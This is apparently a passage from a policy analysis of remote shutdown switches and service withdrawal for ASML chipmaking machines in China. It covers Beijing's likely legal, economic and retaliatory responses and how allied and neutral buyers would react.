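The threat of losing service may now be adding to the pressure on China to build its own lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* notes that the first Chinese DUV machines are due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which the original MATCH Act would have cut off by name from ASML's service. But SMIC was already testing an earlier version in September 2025, seven months before the bill reached Congress.

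### The first days after a shutdown

If some of ASML's machines in Chinese fabs suddenly stopped and wouldn't restart, the fabs would disconnect every machine still running. Engineers would then compare the software on stopped and working machines, as the researchers did with the Polish trains, and try restoring an older copy on one machine before risking the rest.

Reuters reports that about 100 recent graduates work full-time taking apart and reassembling components from ASML's DUV and EUV machines, while a camera over each desk records how they do it. Because this is practice with hardware, it would help a rival more in replacing damaged parts than in breaking a software lock.

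The government could also pressure ASML's employees in China. A supply-chain decree of April 2026 lets officials stop people who violate Chinese countermeasures from leaving the country, and this may include foreigners, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). Officials could force employees to repair machines or hand over manuals and spare parts. But the employees probably couldn't release a lock if only colleagues in Veldhoven had the key, and ASML could cancel their passwords within minutes.

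A company planning a shutdown would want to bring its overseas staff home first. But Chinese fabs would notice if ASML's engineers all left in the same week, and might disconnect their machines before the shutdown command arrived.

### Punishing the vendor

China issued a second decree that April, and the two give it several ways to punish a company that disables Chinese machines. Decree 834 covers foreign companies that interrupt normal business with Chinese customers or seriously damage China's supply chains, which a deliberate shutdown would presumably do. Decree 835 covers anyone who helps a foreign government enforce measures that China considers an unlawful use of power outside that government's borders. An American order to ASML would fit Decree 835 better than a Dutch one, because the Netherlands would be regulating its own company.

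Under Decree 835, officials can place a company on a "malicious entity list", freeze its assets, fine it, and ban it from trading or investing in China. They can extend these penalties to companies it controls. Chinese customers can sue for damages, and Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) says the authorities will support them. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) notes that the decree also raises the possibility of criminal charges, which earlier Chinese rules on foreign sanctions didn't mention.

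China is using such powers more often. It added 67 names to its older "unreliable entity list" in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to Jones Day. On 2 May 2026 it issued its first order forbidding people and companies to comply with particular American sanctions. Most of the targets so far have been American defence companies, which China can punish without hurting its own fabs.

Retaliating against ASML would be more awkward, because freezing its assets would give it even less reason to send the parts and engineers that Chinese fabs need. The threat of retaliation is therefore most useful before a shutdown, while ASML still has sales in China to lose. After a shutdown, Beijing would probably hold back some penalties so that it could bargain to get the machines working again.

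### Minerals, hacking and force

Beijing could also put pressure on the governments behind a shutdown. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to answer the MATCH Act by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. Like a halt in chip production, these limits would take effect only as foreign manufacturers used up their stocks. Beijing could loosen the limits gradually in return for concessions. It apparently bargained this way with Washington in 2025, over chip-design software and rare earths.

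China might respond with a shutdown of its own. Chinese companies make many of the solar inverters and other connected devices in Western countries, and Beijing could order them to disable some. Whether they could do this on a large scale is as uncertain as whether ASML could remotely shut down its machines. Hackers working for the Chinese government could instead attack ASML's network or American data centres. Either side could carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

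A military response seems unlikely if the shutdown is the only grievance, because stopping DUV machines would reduce computing power only gradually, which is hardly worth a war. The risk would be much higher during a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing might see a shutdown as the first step of an attack.

### If the rival knows about the switch

A rival that knows about a remote off switch will probably remove it or avoid products that have one. For example, a buyer who knows that a chip needs an expiring licence can refuse to buy it.

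However, a country can remain dependent on a supplier for many years after it recognises the danger. Twenty years after China's government made self-sufficiency in chips a goal, the country's fabs still import nearly all of their advanced lithography machines. Researchers at Georgetown University found that China had made little progress in lithography over the previous five years despite government support, according to Fang (2025) in *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*. Chinese DUV machines now exist, but the country's chipmakers are cautious about adopting them, Hardwareluxx reports.

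This reply works for service withdrawal, which is slow but doesn't depend on secrecy, so a government could announce the withdrawal and keep most of its effect. Announcing a remote stop would probably make it useless.

### If the rival doesn't know

A secret switch can't deter a government that doesn't know it exists, but it could still be useful for sabotage, where surprise is an advantage.

A government might try to get some of both by hinting that a switch exists without explaining how it works. The 2024 story had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Chinese planners who read it would have to plan for a captured EUV machine that might stop working, but they wouldn't know what to look for in its software.

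Even a hint of a shut-off switch can make a rival take precautions, as in 2025, when Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips without publishing any evidence of a switch. A hint works better when precautions are expensive or impossible, as they would be if the switch were already in a captured machine's software.

### If somebody has already used it

A second remote shutdown would probably be much less effective than the first. Owners in other countries would disconnect their machines, and engineers could study the ones that had been shut down. If the first command reached 80 percent of a country's machines and the owners then left only a tenth of them connected, an equally effective second command would reach 8 percent.

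Service withdrawal is harder for a rival to prepare for. Washington's 2025 ban on chip-design software caused alarm even though American toolmakers had left advanced Chinese fabs three years earlier. But Beijing then imposed conditions on Synopsys that would make the ban harder to repeat, so a rival can learn from a cut-off even when it can't end its dependence.

Because the switch can probably be used only once, its holder also has a reason to use it early. If China disconnected a fifth of its remaining connected machines every year, then after three years a remote stop could reach only 51 percent of those connected at the start. Officials who expected to need the switch one day might feel pressure to use it before they had good evidence of a dangerous AI project. Beijing could guess this and disconnect the machines sooner.

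### How allies and neutral buyers would react

Proof that a vendor can disable its products would worry many customers who were never the target. South Korean chipmakers use ASML's machines in their fabs in China, and a command meant for Chinese companies could stop those machines too if it selected them by country. Buyers of Nvidia's chips could also complain that the company had told them no such feature existed.

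Companies have already changed how they buy and ship chipmaking tools to escape American control. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and remove American citizens from their supply chains. In 2016, the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were about equal to all US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. By 2024, their sales were about three times those exports, because they shipped far more from other countries. Proof that a remote shutdown switch exists would give buyers in Europe, the Gulf and Asia a similar reason to avoid equipment that Washington could order shut down.

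European governments might give companies legal protection if they refuse such orders. CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a trade expert thinks the EU could respond to the MATCH Act with its blocking statute, a 1996 law that protects European companies from foreign sanctions. European and Chinese law would then both discourage ASML from obeying Washington. In early December, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member state comes under economic pressure, according to Global Times. The EU could hardly protect ASML in the same way if the Dutch government itself decided to disable the machines.

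Few of these buyers could switch suppliers quickly, since China will need its own DUV machines for years and Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for Chinese customers. No chipmaker is known to have cancelled an EUV order because of the 2024 story. Buyers would more likely ask for contract protections, such as the right to run machines offline, copies of the software held by a trusted third party, or an independent inspection of the code. A vendor that agreed to all of these would keep its customers, but its remote shutdown would be much less likely to work.
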